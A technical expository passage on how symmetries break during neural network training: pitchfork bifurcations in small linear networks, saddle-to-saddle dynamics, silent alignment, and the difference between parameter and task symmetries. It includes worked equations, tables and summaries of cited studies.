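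An animal may also choose a target before it turns. Pigeons choosing between two gaps fly along similar paths, first straight ahead and then toward one gap. According to *Gap selection and steering during obstacle avoidance in pigeons*, a bird with delayed steering may start moving before it turns, even if it is already aiming at a gap. By that reasoning, the insects, which visibly turned at 110° and 90°, may have chosen their targets earlier. A later study of walking stick insects, *Contrast and luminance dependence of target choice and visual orientation*, found a pattern similar to that of the flies and locusts, although some of the stick insects walked in loops before settling on a target.

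The case of three targets is the most disputed. *A weighted model of perception and decision-making between targets of finite size* (Strickland and Bernoff, 2026) gives the targets a width, where earlier models treated them as points. The model reproduces the fork between two targets. With three, the middle target comes to dominate, and the outer ones become stable only through separate fold bifurcations, so the animal does not drop an outer target and then choose again. An animal with little noise in its heading then goes to the middle target much more often than to the others.

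The older account also predicts unequal chances for three equally attractive targets. If an animal drops the left or right target at random and then picks at random between the other two, it reaches the middle target half the time and each outer target a quarter of the time. Strickland and Bernoff get this 1:2:1 split only when they add enough noise. Mirror symmetry swaps the outer two targets, so their chances must match, but it leaves the middle target in place, so its chance can differ.

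### Counting the choices

Symmetry implies an even split between two targets, and Sridhar and colleagues describe the choice as random, but the main text of their article gives no count of left and right choices. Before fitting the fork, they folded the trajectories about the midline, which removes the difference between left and right. Their significance test compared the fit with one to scrambled trajectories, so it is evidence that the paths fork, but not that the animals chose each side equally often. The closest thing to a measured split comes from the zebrafish that followed three unevenly spaced virtual fish. The zebrafish treated the two that were close together as a single target and spent a similar amount of time with that pair as with the lone fish.

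A small sample cannot show that flies choose without bias. If 30 flies chose at random and independently, between 10 and 20 of them would go right in about 96% of experiments, but a moderate bias could also produce a result in that range. Even a perfect split across many animals would not show that each animal's choice was arbitrary. A population with equal numbers of strongly left-handed and strongly right-handed flies would also divide evenly, although each fly's choice would be almost entirely predictable.

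We can separate these possibilities by returning the same fly to the starting point many times and counting how often it goes each way. If it goes left about as often as right, the choice is arbitrary for that fly. If it nearly always goes left, it has a bias of its own. This works because the fly chooses anew on each trial. To repeat the test for a goal acquired in training, we would have to train another network from the start each time.

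## How does symmetry break when a deep linear network is trained?

A *deep linear network* only multiplies its input by one matrix of weights after another, and mathematicians can work out much of how it trains without running it. Ordinary networks also apply a nonlinear function between the multiplications, such as one that replaces negative values with zero, and the theory of how they train is much less complete. Deep linear networks break symmetry as they train, but in most of the fully solved cases the broken symmetry affects the weights without changing what the network computes.

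### Why a linear network does not learn linearly

A two-layer linear network multiplies its input x, a list of numbers, by a matrix W₁ to get the values of the hidden units, then multiplies those by a matrix W₂ to get the output, W₂W₁x. The loss is half the average squared difference between the output and the correct answer. Under *gradient flow*, which is gradient descent with vanishingly small steps, each weight changes at a rate equal to minus the slope of the loss with respect to that weight.

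The product W₂W₁ is a single matrix, so the second layer adds nothing to what the network can compute, but it does change how the network learns. With one matrix, the loss is a bowl-shaped quadratic function of the weights. With two, the weights multiply each other, so the loss contains fourth-degree terms, and how fast a weight changes depends on the size of the weights it multiplies. If all the weights are zero, none of them moves, because changing any one of them leaves the output at zero.

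The all-zero network is therefore an equilibrium, but an unstable one if there is anything to learn. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025), a survey, reviews the general result that, under the squared loss, every local minimum of a deep linear network is also a global minimum and every other point of zero gradient is a saddle. Training can slow down near a saddle, but there is no suboptimal local minimum where it could get stuck.

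The *singular value decomposition* is the easiest way to describe what such a network has to learn. It splits any matrix into separate channels. Each channel picks out one direction in the input, multiplies the signal along it by a positive number, the *singular value*, and sends the result along one direction in the output. For instance, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns (1, 1) into (3, 3) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so its two channels have singular values 3 and 1. The number of channels is the matrix's *rank*. If the inputs are *whitened*, meaning that their components are uncorrelated and equally large, then the loss, apart from a constant, is half the sum of the squared differences between the entries of W₂W₁ and those of a target matrix. The target matrix records how the correct outputs correlate with the inputs, and its channels are the *modes* that the network has to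 learn.

### Two weights make a pitchfork

The smallest network has one input, one hidden unit and one output, with weights a and b, and its output is abx. Let the correct answer be sx, where s is positive, and add a penalty of strength λ on large weights, as people who train networks often do. With inputs whose average square is 1, the loss is

L = ½(s − ab)² + (λ/2)(a² + b²)

and gradient flow gives

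da/dt = (s − ab)b − λa

db/dt = (s − ab)a − λb

If a and b start equal, they stay equal, and their common value w follows

dw/dt = (s − λ)w − w³

This is the normal form of the pitchfork, with r = s − λ. If the penalty λ exceeds the signal strength s, both weights shrink to zero. If the signal is stronger, w settles at √(s − λ) or −√(s − λ).

Random starting weights are not equal, but adding and subtracting the two equations shows what happens to them:

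d(a + b)/dt = (s − λ − ab)(a + b)

d(a − b)/dt = −(s + λ − ab)(a − b)

Near the origin, the difference between the weights shrinks at the rate s + λ, while their sum grows at the rate s − λ. The sum's rate of change is always a multiple of the sum, so the sum never crosses zero, and its initial sign determines the branch. Suppose s = 1 and λ = 0.1, and the weights start at a = 0.02 and b = −0.01. Their product has the wrong sign for the task because it is slightly negative, but their sum is positive. So b rises through zero, and both weights end at √0.9, or about 0.95. If both starting signs were reversed, both weights would end at about −0.95.

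Whether both weights end up positive or both negative, their product is 0.9 and the output is 0.9x. Flipping both signs is a *parameter symmetry*, a change to the weights that leaves the input-output function unchanged. *Informative Fisher Modes in Neural Networks* (Ersoy, Ladewig and Wiesner, 2026) analyses the same loss and classes the sign flip as architectural for this reason. Training leaves the weights in one of two mirror-image states, as buckling does to the column, but the network's outputs alone don't show which one.

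Two of the influences on the column are missing here. The bias h is exactly zero, which Hanggi, Moss and McClintock thought impossible in a macroscopic physical system, because the data affect the loss only through ab and the penalty only through a² + b², and flipping both signs changes neither. Noise acts differently too. In practice, programmers use *stochastic gradient descent*, which computes each step from a few randomly chosen examples. A step of size η on one example, with input x and answer y, multiplies a + b by

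1 + η[x(y − abx) − λ]

This factor is positive unless the step is large. The random choice of examples can therefore change how fast a + b grows but not its sign, whereas a gust of wind can push a straight column to either side. The starting weights alone determine the branch, so if positive and negative starting values of a + b are equally likely, training follows each branch half the time.

### Bifurcation and escape

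In the two-weight network, a true bifurcation occurs only if λ or s changes. Ersoy and colleagues study the effect of gradually lowering the penalty λ. Their example has two modes, with strengths 1.2 and 0.8, each with its own pair of weights. Above λ = 1.2, the best network has all its weights at zero. As λ falls past 1.2, the first pair splits off from zero in a pitchfork, and at 0.8 the second pair does the same. At λ = 0.3, the product of the weights is 0.9 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second.

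In ordinary training, the data and the penalty stay the same, so the landscape does not change and nothing bifurcates. The origin is a saddle from the first step if s exceeds λ, and the weights start near it and slide away. This corresponds to the column whose full load arrives at once, where the offset has most of the influence. There is no slow passage through r = 0 during which a weak bias could add up. (It would be different if the data changed during training so that s rose gradually past λ.)

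A gradual sweep of the penalty and training without a penalty both favour the stronger mode, but for different reasons. In the sweep, the stronger mode reaches its threshold first, and if the sweep stops at λ = 1, the network never learns the weaker one. Without a penalty, the network learns both modes, but the stronger one grows faster and so appears first.

Depth also changes the bifurcation. Put three weights in a row, all equal to w, and the flow becomes

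dw/dt = (s − w³)w² − λw

When w is small, the penalty term is the largest, so zero is stable for every positive λ. With s = 1, a solution away from zero first appears at λ ≈ 0.47, where w is already about 0.63, and its loss falls below that of the all-zero network only when λ drops under about 0.40. There is therefore no pitchfork at zero, and the best solution changes in a jump. According to Ersoy and colleagues, in deep linear networks whose weights line up with the target, this change is continuous with one hidden layer and discontinuous with two or more. With the penalty, local minima are no longer guaranteed to be global, and a deeper network can get trapped at zero. With s = 1 and λ = 0.01, a common starting weight of 0.02 grows, but one of 0.005 decays to zero and the network learns nothing.

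### The exact solution

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the case without a penalty. Write u for the product ab. Its rate of change is (a² + b²)(s − ab), and if a and b are equal, this is

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

The solution is an S-shaped curve,

u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1)e^(−2st))

where u₀ is the product at the start. It reaches half its final value at t = ln(s/u₀ − 1)/(2s). For a target with three modes:

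| Strength of the mode, s | Half strength, from u₀ = 0.0001 | Half strength, from u₀ = 0.00000001 | Time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.72 | 3.25 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 2.48 | 4.78 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 4.61 | 9.21 | 2.20 |

When the strongest mode has grown from u₀ = 0.0001 to half its final strength, the middle one has reached about 5% of its own final strength and the weakest about 0.3%. A smaller u₀ makes each mode rise later but just as quickly. Because the network learns the modes one after another, the loss falls in steps. It starts at ½(9 + 4 + 1) = 7, drops to 2.5 when the network has learned the first mode, to 0.5 when it has learned the second, and then to zero. If u₀ is small enough, the loss stays nearly constant between the drops, because the weights are close to a saddle at which the network has learned some of the modes and the others are at zero. Researchers call this pattern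 *saddle-to-saddle dynamics*.

A network splits into separate two-weight problems only if its starting weights are already aligned with the target. The first matrix must pick out the target's input directions, the second must feed its output directions, and the two must be *balanced*, which for two weights a and b means a² = b². *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) credits Fukumizu with a 1998 exact solution that also needed balanced weights, and notes that ordinary random weights are not balanced.

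An imbalance between two weights matters when it starts out large, because without a penalty, gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant. If s = 1 and the weights start at 0.02 and 0.005, a² − b² stays at 0.000375 and both weights end within a hundredth of a percent of 1, so the balanced solution is nearly right. If they start at 3 and 0, they end at about 3.02 and 0.33. Almost all the change is in the second weight, and the product approaches 1 along a simple exponential curve with no plateau. A network that starts with large weights can thus avoid the saddle.

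### How large the random start is

Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, turned this contrast into a theorem about networks with random weights. Let every hidden layer have n units, and let every weight start as an independent normal variable with mean zero and variance n^(−γ). (Here γ is an exponent, not the speed of a sweep.) They proved that as n grows:

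- if γ is below 1, the start is very close to a global minimum and far from every saddle;
- if γ is above 1, the start is very close to a saddle and far from every global minimum;
- at γ = 1, the two distances are of the same order.

At γ = 2, a network that is a hundred times wider starts about ten times closer to a saddle. When γ is below 1, the weights barely need to change, and the network learns much as a single matrix would. This is often called lazy learning. According to the 2025 survey, width alone does not produce it, because the choice of starting weights can cause it in narrow networks or prevent it in infinitely wide ones.

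Jacot and colleagues trained four-layer networks of width 10, 100 and 1,000, with ten seeds for each. As width increased, the plateaus grew longer for γ above 1 and disappeared for γ below 1. Runs with different seeds also became more alike, whether γ was above, below or equal to 1.

The size of the starting weights can also affect what the network computes. In another of their experiments, the network saw only 20% of the entries of a 30 × 30 matrix of rank 1 and had to fill in the rest. Many matrices match the visible entries exactly, and the training loss does not distinguish between them. Networks with large starting weights ended at matrices of nearly full rank, and their errors on the hidden entries were at least as large as those of a network that always answered zero. With small starting weights, the error on the hidden entries approached zero. These results were averaged over seven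 seeds. The difference came from the size of the starting weights, which the experimenters chose, rather than from chance.

### The first escape

Jacot and colleagues studied small initializations by fixing the width, drawing random normal weights, multiplying them all by a factor α, and letting α approach zero. As α shrinks, the weights spend longer near the origin before leaving it. The theorem about this first escape assumes that the cost is a convex function of the matrix the network computes, that its minimum is not at the zero matrix, and that the gradient of the cost at zero, also a matrix, has a single largest singular value. Under these conditions, as α approaches zero, the path away from the origin approaches that of a network with one unit in each hidden layer, embedded in the wider network and rotated.

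This happens with probability 1 in networks of up to three layers. For deeper networks, the proof gives only a probability of at least one half, because it does not rule out that gradient flow gets stuck at the origin or at saddles connected to it. The probability is conjectured to be 1 there as well.

The time to escape grows like ln(1/α) for two layers and like 1/α^(L − 2) for L > 2 layers. Reducing α from 0.01 to 0.0001 doubles this time in a two-layer network and multiplies it by ten thousand in a four-layer one. The theorem describes a limit, so it does not determine how closely a network with a given α will follow the path.

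A *rotation* here means that one weight matrix turns the hidden layer's values, treated as the coordinates of an arrow, and the next matrix turns them back, so the network's function does not change. Reflections also count as rotations. Giving the two-weight network n hidden units shows how a random start selects a rotation. The weights a and b become lists of n numbers, and the output becomes (a₁b₁ + … + aₙbₙ)x. The earlier equations still hold, except that a + b is now an arrow. Under the equation for d(a + b)/dt, this arrow grows or shrinks but does not turn. If the penalty is weaker than the signal, both lists end as the same arrow, which has length √(s − λ) and points in the direction a + b had at the start.

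With one hidden unit, the arrow can point in only two directions, and we have the pitchfork again. With two hidden units, the two prongs become a circle, and with more they become a sphere, and the whole circle or sphere is the attractor. After a disturbance, training restores the arrow's length but not its direction. Ersoy and colleagues count these neutral directions for any two-layer network with a penalty. If 100 hidden units have learned one mode, the weights can drift in 99 directions without changing the loss or the function. With three modes, they can drift in 294.

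Two training runs with different random seeds will almost certainly give different weights, but in the limit of small initial weights, the two sets of weights differ only by a rotation as they leave the origin. The network's function follows the same course in both runs.

### What is conjectured about later saddles

After the first escape, the weights approach a saddle at which the network has rank 1. Jacot and colleagues conjecture that the weights then leave along the path of a network with two units per layer, approach a saddle of rank 2, and continue in this way until they reach a minimum. If this is right, gradient flow from tiny weights fits the data with rank 1, then rank 2, and so on, stopping at the first rank that works. Only the rotations are random. When Jacot and colleagues trained a four-layer network to learn a 10 × 10 matrix of rank 3, they saw three plateaus in the loss,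 as the conjecture predicts.

They give two reasons why their proof does not extend past the first saddle. First, starting from normally distributed random weights makes it almost certain that the weights do not leave the origin in an exceptional direction, but there is no such randomness in the approach to the next saddle. Adding a little noise to the weights there would solve this problem. Second, in networks with more than two layers, the later saddles have a different shape from the origin. The loss curves upward along the directions the network has already used and is flat to second order along the directions by which it must leave. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), saddle-to-saddle dynamics over the whole course of training was still an open problem, especially for deeper networks, although proofs existed for certain linear networks and for two-layer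 nonlinear networks on particular data.

### Every jump in a diagonal network

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Pesme and Flammarion, 2023) proves the full sequence for a simpler architecture, the two-layer *diagonal linear network*. This network has one output and a separate pair of weights, uᵢ and vᵢ, for each input i. It computes a weighted sum of its inputs, where the weight on input i is βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. Each pair is a two-weight network like the one above, but the pairs interact when the inputs are correlated, because each pair then affects how much error remains for the others.

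They start every u at √2·α and every v at zero. Let ξᵢ be the push on input i so far, meaning minus the slope of the loss with respect to βᵢ, added up over time. The flow then gives

βᵢ = α² sinh(2ξᵢ)

For α = 0.001, a push of 5 brings βᵢ to only about 0.01, while a push of 6.9 brings it to about 0.5. As α shrinks, βᵢ stays near zero until the push reaches ln(1/α) or −ln(1/α), then abruptly jumps away from zero. If we measure time and push in units of ln(1/α), these thresholds are 1 and −1.

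Between jumps, the network sits at a saddle, where β gives the lowest loss possible with some of the weights held at zero. The pushes on the inputs with those weights keep growing at constant rates. When a push reaches 1 or −1, the network jumps to the β with the lowest loss that the pushes allow. A push of 1 allows a positive weight, a push of −1 allows a negative weight, and any push in between requires a weight of zero.

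Pesme and Flammarion work through an example with two inputs. Suppose the inputs have average squares of 1 and 0.1, the average of their product is 0.2, and the correct weights are −0.2 and 2. (The paper prints −0.2 in place of 0.1, but an average square cannot be negative, and the saddles that the paper lists require 0.1.) The algorithm then gives:

| Time, in units of ln(1/α) | Weights on the two inputs | Loss |
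|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0 and 0 | 0.14 |
| 5 to 6.7 | 0.2 and 0 | 0.12 |
| 6.7 to 23.3 | 0 and 1.6 | 0.012 |
| after 23.3 | −0.2 and 2 | 0 |

The network initially gives the first input a positive weight, although the correct weight is negative. This happens because the first input tends to rise and fall with the second, which is the one that matters, and so correlates with the answer. Once the second input gains a weight, the first input's weight drops to zero and stays there while its push moves from 1 to −1. Learning therefore does not always add one mode after another. When the inputs are uncorrelated, the weights appear one at a time, the largest first, at times close to 1/|βᵢ|. This agrees with the half-strength formula of Saxe and colleagues, whose leading term is ln(1/α)/s when u₀ is about α².

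Pesme and Flammarion also find that, contrary to a common belief, the weights in their networks do not always leave a saddle in the direction in which the loss curves downward most steeply. The pushes carry over from earlier saddles, so an input that had nearly reached its threshold before the last jump can still reach it before one whose push is now growing faster. The same kind of dependence on earlier saddles caused the difficulty that Jacot and colleagues had with the second saddle.

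When there are fewer examples than weights, many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly. If the starting weights are tiny, the network ends at the setting with the smallest sum of absolute weights. Suppose the only example has inputs 1 and 2 and the answer 2. Any weights with β₁ + 2β₂ = 2 give zero loss, including (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.8). Tiny starting weights lead to (0, 1), while large ones lead close to (0.4, 0.8), which has the smallest sum of squares. These solutions give different answers to new inputs, even though their loss is the same. The scale of the starting weights determines which solution the network reaches, so every run with the same tiny scale gives the same function. As the scale goes to zero, multiplying the starting weights by different constants does not change the limiting solution, but letting some of them shrink much faster than others does.

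Pesme and Flammarion assume almost nothing about the data except that the inputs are in *general position*, which rules out exact coincidences and holds with probability 1 for data from a continuous distribution. Their theorem gives no rate of convergence, and in their simulations the match became worse after each saddle.

### Random directions and noisy steps

Saxe and colleagues' solution assumes weights that already align with the target, which random initial weights do not. In *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026) analysed a network whose hidden layer is smaller than its input. The hidden units start with small weights along random, mutually perpendicular input directions, and the output weights start at zero. They found that learning has two phases when the starting scale ρ is small. In the first phase, whose length barely depends on ρ, the loss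 hardly changes and the network's output stays near zero, but its still very weak channels turn to match the target's directions. Atanasov and colleagues named this *silent alignment* in 2022. In the second phase, the singular values rise from zero, the largest first. A mode of strength s appears at a time of about ln(1/ρ)/(2s), the same leading term as in the aligned solution.

Their result also shows that if the hidden layer has at least as many units as the target has modes, the network ends up computing the target exactly, whatever the random directions were. Those directions still affect the final weights. One of their simulations had 500 inputs, 375 hidden units and a target of rank 275. By their formula, the hidden layer of such a network remains sensitive to about 100 input directions that are unrelated to the target and do not affect the output. The random start determines which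 directions these are. These results require whitened inputs and this particular kind of start, and most of them hold in the limit of very large networks.

The other source of randomness in a training run is the order of the data. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, modelled the noise from randomly chosen examples as a random term in the differential equation. They derived one equation per mode by assuming that the weights are aligned and balanced, then ran experiments where this assumption did not hold. In a six-layer network with five modes, noisy training learned the modes in the same descending order as gradient descent but took longer over each. The noise along a mode is small while the mode is near zero, peaks before the network has fully learned it, and then dies away. The modes settle at the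 same values as without noise if the target outputs contain no random errors, but keep fluctuating if they do.

Most of these results assume that no two modes have exactly the same strength. The escape theorem requires a single largest singular value. Martin and colleagues assume a gap in strength between the last mode that a narrow hidden layer can hold and the first it must leave out. If those two modes are equally strong, the random initialization can determine which of them the network learns, and the learned function then differs from seed to seed.

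## Which broken symmetries change what a network does?

The random initialization of a deep linear network usually affects only its weights, but it can also affect the function the network learns when the hidden layer has room for only one of two equally strong modes. The outcome depends on whether the broken symmetry belongs to the weights or to the task.

Parameter symmetries, such as the sign flip in the two-weight network, change the weights but never the output. *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems* (Ziyin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists the common ones, including swapping hidden units. Reversing the signs of all of a tanh unit's incoming and outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged because tanh is an odd function. Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones also leaves the output unchanged, because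 ReLU passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. A layer of ten tanh units has 10! orderings and 2¹⁰ patterns of sign, so about 3.7 billion settings of the weights compute the same function. Breaking a parameter symmetry picks one of these settings.

A *task symmetry* is a change to the learned function that leaves the training objective unchanged. Suppose a network must report the temperature from two thermometers that always agreed in the training data. A network that reads only the left thermometer has the same loss as one that reads only the right, but the two networks disagree when one thermometer breaks. Breaking a task symmetry therefore selects one of several functions. If the network controls something, this may also select one of several goals.

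The loss, as a function of the weights, can look equally symmetric in both cases. *A General Topological Symmetry Index for Critical Orbits* (2026) points out that this symmetry can come from the architecture, data, activation function and choice of loss acting together. *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Arjevani and Field, 2022) studies networks in which swapping hidden units leaves the loss unchanged whatever the network has to learn. Relabelling the inputs also leaves the loss unchanged, but only because the chosen target treats all inputs alike. To find out which kind of symmetry a training run has broken, we have to compare the trained networks' outputs, including on inputs that were not in the training data.

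### How a wide network behaves like a narrow one

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extends the account of plateaus and sudden drops to several nonlinear networks. It treats a layer as a collection of interchangeable *units*, which can be hidden neurons, convolutional kernels (small pattern detectors that slide across an image) or attention heads (components that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the result).

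Suppose a network with one hidden unit has been trained until its loss can go no lower. A network with two hidden units gives the same output if both units copy the original unit's incoming weights and split its outgoing weight between them, say 30% and 70%. Every gradient is still zero, because the gradients in the wider network are equal or proportional to those in the narrow one. The best one-unit solution therefore reappears as a point of zero gradient in every wider network. If the wider network can reach a lower loss, this point is a saddle under mild conditions. Zhang and colleagues call such points *embedded fixed points*. Adding units whose weights are all zero also embeds a narrow solution, provided that such units output zero.

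The saddles are connected by *invariant manifolds*, which are sets of weights that gradient flow never leaves. Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical. If two ReLU units have proportional weights, the weights stay proportional. While either relation holds, the network can compute only what a narrower one could.

The pitchfork's symmetry condition applies here too. Let D be the difference between the weights of two units. Swapping the units turns D into −D without changing the training rule, so for a given sum of their weights, the rate of change of D is an odd function of D and is zero when D is zero, as it was for the straight column. If that state is unstable, a small initial difference grows, and the units take on different roles in one of two mirror-image ways.

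According to Zhang and colleagues, a network that starts near zero lingers near a saddle where it effectively uses h units, leaves along a manifold with h + 1 effective units, and approaches the next saddle. They trained linear, ReLU, convolutional, quadratic and attention networks on tasks that need two units. At the plateau midway through training, each network's weights had the structure of a one-unit solution. Ziyin and colleagues tracked the distances between pairs of neurons and found that the loss fell fastest around when pairs became distinct.

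Breaking a parameter symmetry affects a network's function, because a network whose units are all identical is less capable. The function doesn't depend on which way the symmetry breaks. If unit 3 takes on a role in one run and unit 7 takes it on in another, relabeling the units gives the same network.

### Whether the data or the start picks the winner

In two-layer networks whose units are linear in their weights, the data give the modes different growth rates, and all the units turn toward the strongest mode together, as in the previous section. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if the weights start at a small size ε, the remainder is of order ε^(1 − s₂/s₁) when their component along the strongest mode reaches order 1, where s₁ and s₂ are the strengths of the two strongest modes. For ε = 0.001, the remainder is about 0.1 if the two strengths are 3 and 2, and about 0.01 if they are 3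 and 1.

Zhang and colleagues also tested this on handwritten digits. They trained networks with 1,000 hidden units to tell two digits apart, starting from weights of about one millionth. The middle plateau lasted longer when the digits were hard to tell apart. The singular value that governs this plateau is 1.38 for the pair 3 and 5, compared with 3.90 for 0 and 1.

Other units have an output that is quadratic in their incoming weights, as in networks that square their hidden values and in a simplified form of attention. These units grow faster than exponentially. In the simplest case, a weight follows dv/dt = v², which gives 1/v = 1/v(0) − t. If two units start at 0.0011 and 0.0010, the first reaches 1 at t ≈ 908, when the second has reached only 0.011. Under exponential growth, the first would have stayed just 10% ahead. The unit with the largest initial weight therefore grows first, while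 the rest are still small.

This explains two differences between the architectures. Adding units hardly changes the loss curve of a linear network, but it shortens the plateaus of the attention network, because the largest random starts are closer together when there are more of them. When Zhang and colleagues made all the modes equally strong, the linear network lost every plateau except the first and learned the modes together, while the attention network kept its plateaus in shorter form.

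The last result qualifies the claim that it doesn't matter which unit wins. If several components of a task are equally strong and a network still learns them one at a time, the data don't favor any of them, so the initialization must determine which comes first. During the plateau, runs with different seeds can then compute different functions at the same loss. The difference disappears once the network learns the remaining components, but it remains if training stops early or the network has too few units.

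It is still uncertain how far this theory extends. Its analysis of training dynamics covers two-layer networks, relies partly on heuristic arguments, and does not apply to networks that start with large random weights. It also fails for tanh networks after the first escape, because proportional tanh units do not stay proportional. For deep ReLU networks, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, show that small weights first turn toward one of several *escape directions* and then grow along it. They prove that in the fastest escape direction the deeper layers are close to rank 1. But a given initialization need not lead to the fastest direction, and they only conjecture what happens at later saddles.

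Researchers have also found bifurcations in nonlinear loss landscapes by varying something that ordinary training holds fixed. Alexander (2026), in *The Non-Linearity Perturbation Threshold*, gradually changes the activation function of a two-layer network from linear to tanh. With ten hidden units and a weight penalty, the solution loses stability about 72% of the way along. The bifurcation is very nearly a pitchfork, since the quadratic coefficient, which is zero in an exact pitchfork, is about 0.5% of the cubic coefficient. With 20 or more units, this bifurcation does not occur. The paper is a single-author preprint drafted with the help of language models, and some of its numbers are inconsistent. It gives two slopes for the rise of the threshold with width, 0.01 and 0.057 per unit, and neither gives 0.72 at ten units. Liu (2025), in *Nonlinear Dynamics in Optimization Landscape of Shallow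 Neural Networks*, varies how strongly a ReLU-like unit suppresses negative values, and finds that less symmetric solutions branch off from the global minimum at three critical settings, none of which lies strictly between the linear network and the ordinary ReLU. *Symmetry & critical points for a model shallow neural network* (2020) treats the width as a continuous number and finds a critical point that becomes a local minimum at a width of about 5.58.

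### One hidden unit and two equal tasks

A network with two inputs, two outputs and one hidden unit is enough to show a task symmetry breaking. It should copy each input to the corresponding output, so its target is the 2 × 2 identity matrix. The hidden unit can carry only one number, so it cannot pass on both inputs.

Let u be the pair of weights into the hidden unit and v the pair of weights out of it, both treated as arrows in the plane. With whitened inputs, the loss is

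L = ½(2 − 2u·v + |u|²|v|²)

and gradient flow gives du/dt = v − |v|²u and dv/dt = u − |u|²v. If u and v start as the same small arrow p, they stay equal, and

dp/dt = (1 − |p|²)p

The right-hand side is a multiple of p, so the arrow grows to length 1 without turning. The loss falls from 1 to ½ whatever the arrow's direction. The trained network passes on the part of the input along p and discards the perpendicular part.

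| Direction of p at the start | Output for the input (1, 0) | Output for the input (0, 1) | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 0.5 |
| 45° | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| 90° | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.5 |

The first network copies the first input, and its output does not depend on the second. The last network does the opposite. The task symmetry rotates the inputs and outputs together, which leaves the identity matrix unchanged but turns one finished network into another. Replacing p with −p is the sign flip again, a parameter symmetry that leaves the function unchanged. Starts at 0° and 180° therefore give the same function, but starts at 0° and 90° give different ones.

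A second hidden unit removes the choice because the network can then copy both inputs. Every pair of perpendicular arrows of length 1 does this equally well. The random start still determines which pair the network learns, but this breaks only a parameter symmetry, so it no longer affects what the network does.

The argument also applies to ReLU networks. Arjevani and Field use k ReLU units to fit the sum of the positive parts of d inputs. When k equals d and there are at least six inputs, the loss landscape contains a family of poor local minima whose symmetry singles out one input. The critical point that became a minimum at a width of 5.58 belongs to this family. Since relabelling the inputs leaves the loss unchanged, each such minimum has d versions, one for each input that can be singled out. Adding two hidden units turns all these minima into saddles, which training can leave.

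### When one direction is slightly better

Exact ties are rare, so let the target have singular values 1 + δ and 1. Call the components of p along the better and the worse direction a and b. They follow

da/dt = (1 + δ − |p|²)a

db/dt = (1 − |p|²)b

The ratio a/b therefore grows at rate δ at all times, including after the network escapes the origin. Each component starts at 0.001 and must grow by a factor of about 1,000 to reach full size. If the network starts mainly along the worse direction, this takes ln 1,000, or about 6.9, units of time, during which the better direction gains a factor of 1,000^δ on the worse one.

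| Advantage of the better direction, δ | Relative gain before escape | Chance that the worse direction leads at escape | Time for a/b to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | never |
| 0.01 | 1.07 | 48% | 230 |
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 30% | 23 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 2% | 4.6 |

The third column assumes that all starting directions are equally likely. At δ = 0.01 the starting direction almost entirely determines which direction leads when the loss drops, and at δ = 0.5 the objective does.

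The last column shows what happens afterwards. With any positive δ, the worse direction is a saddle, and the weights drift toward the better one at rate δ. When δ = 0.01, the function a network has learned after 20 units of time still depends mostly on its random initialization, but after 1,000 units every seed leads to nearly the same function. Whether two solutions count as equivalent therefore depends on training time as well as the difference in loss. In this network, δ has little influence as long as its product with the training time is well below 1.

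A tie of this kind requires at least two outputs. The matrix of correlations between two inputs and two outputs can have two equal singular values, but with one output the correlations form a single vector, which has one direction. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, prove a version of this for deep networks with smooth activation functions and one output. Even if the target contains several features, they all begin to grow together, in proportions fixed by the target and the data. The starting weights affect how long the network takes to escape the saddle but not the direction in which it escapes. The theorem requires some linear correlation between the inputs and the target, so it does not apply when, for example, the target is the square of an input distributed symmetrically around zero.

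### Functions that agree on the training data

Even a network with plenty of hidden units can learn any of several solutions when the training data don't determine a single one. In the thermometer example, suppose the network outputs β₁x₁ + β₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the left and right readings, measured as deviations from the average. In training, the two readings were always equal and the correct answer was their common value, so every pair with β₁ + β₂ = 1 has zero loss. Conflicting readings reveal which pair the network has learned. Given 1 on the left and −1 on the right, it outputs β₁ − β₂, which is 1 if it relies on the left thermometer, −1 if it relies on the right, and 0 if it averages them.

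The outcome depends on how many layers of weights the network uses for each reading. Each reading has its own chain of weights. The weights in a chain all start at the same small positive value, and β is their product. The quantity that gradient flow conserves depends on the length of the chain. The table shows the response to the conflicting readings when the left chain starts at 0.0011 and the right chain at 0.0010. In the last column, the starting values are instead the absolute values of random normal numbers with a standard deviation of 0.001.

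| Layers | Quantity that training conserves | Response, left start slightly larger | Runs with a response beyond ±0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | w₁ − w₂ | 0.0001 | none |
| 2 | w₁/w₂ | 0.095 | 29% |
| 3 | 1/w₁ − 1/w₂ | practically 1 | 99.9% |

If we exchange the two starting values, the responses change sign. A one-layer network averages the thermometers whatever the seed. A three-layer network relies almost completely on one of them, and a difference of one ten-thousandth between the starting weights determines which. The quadratic units showed the same rich-get-richer growth, but any unit could fill any role, so it did not matter which one won. In the three-layer network, each chain is attached to its own thermometer, so the winning chain determines the function the network computes.

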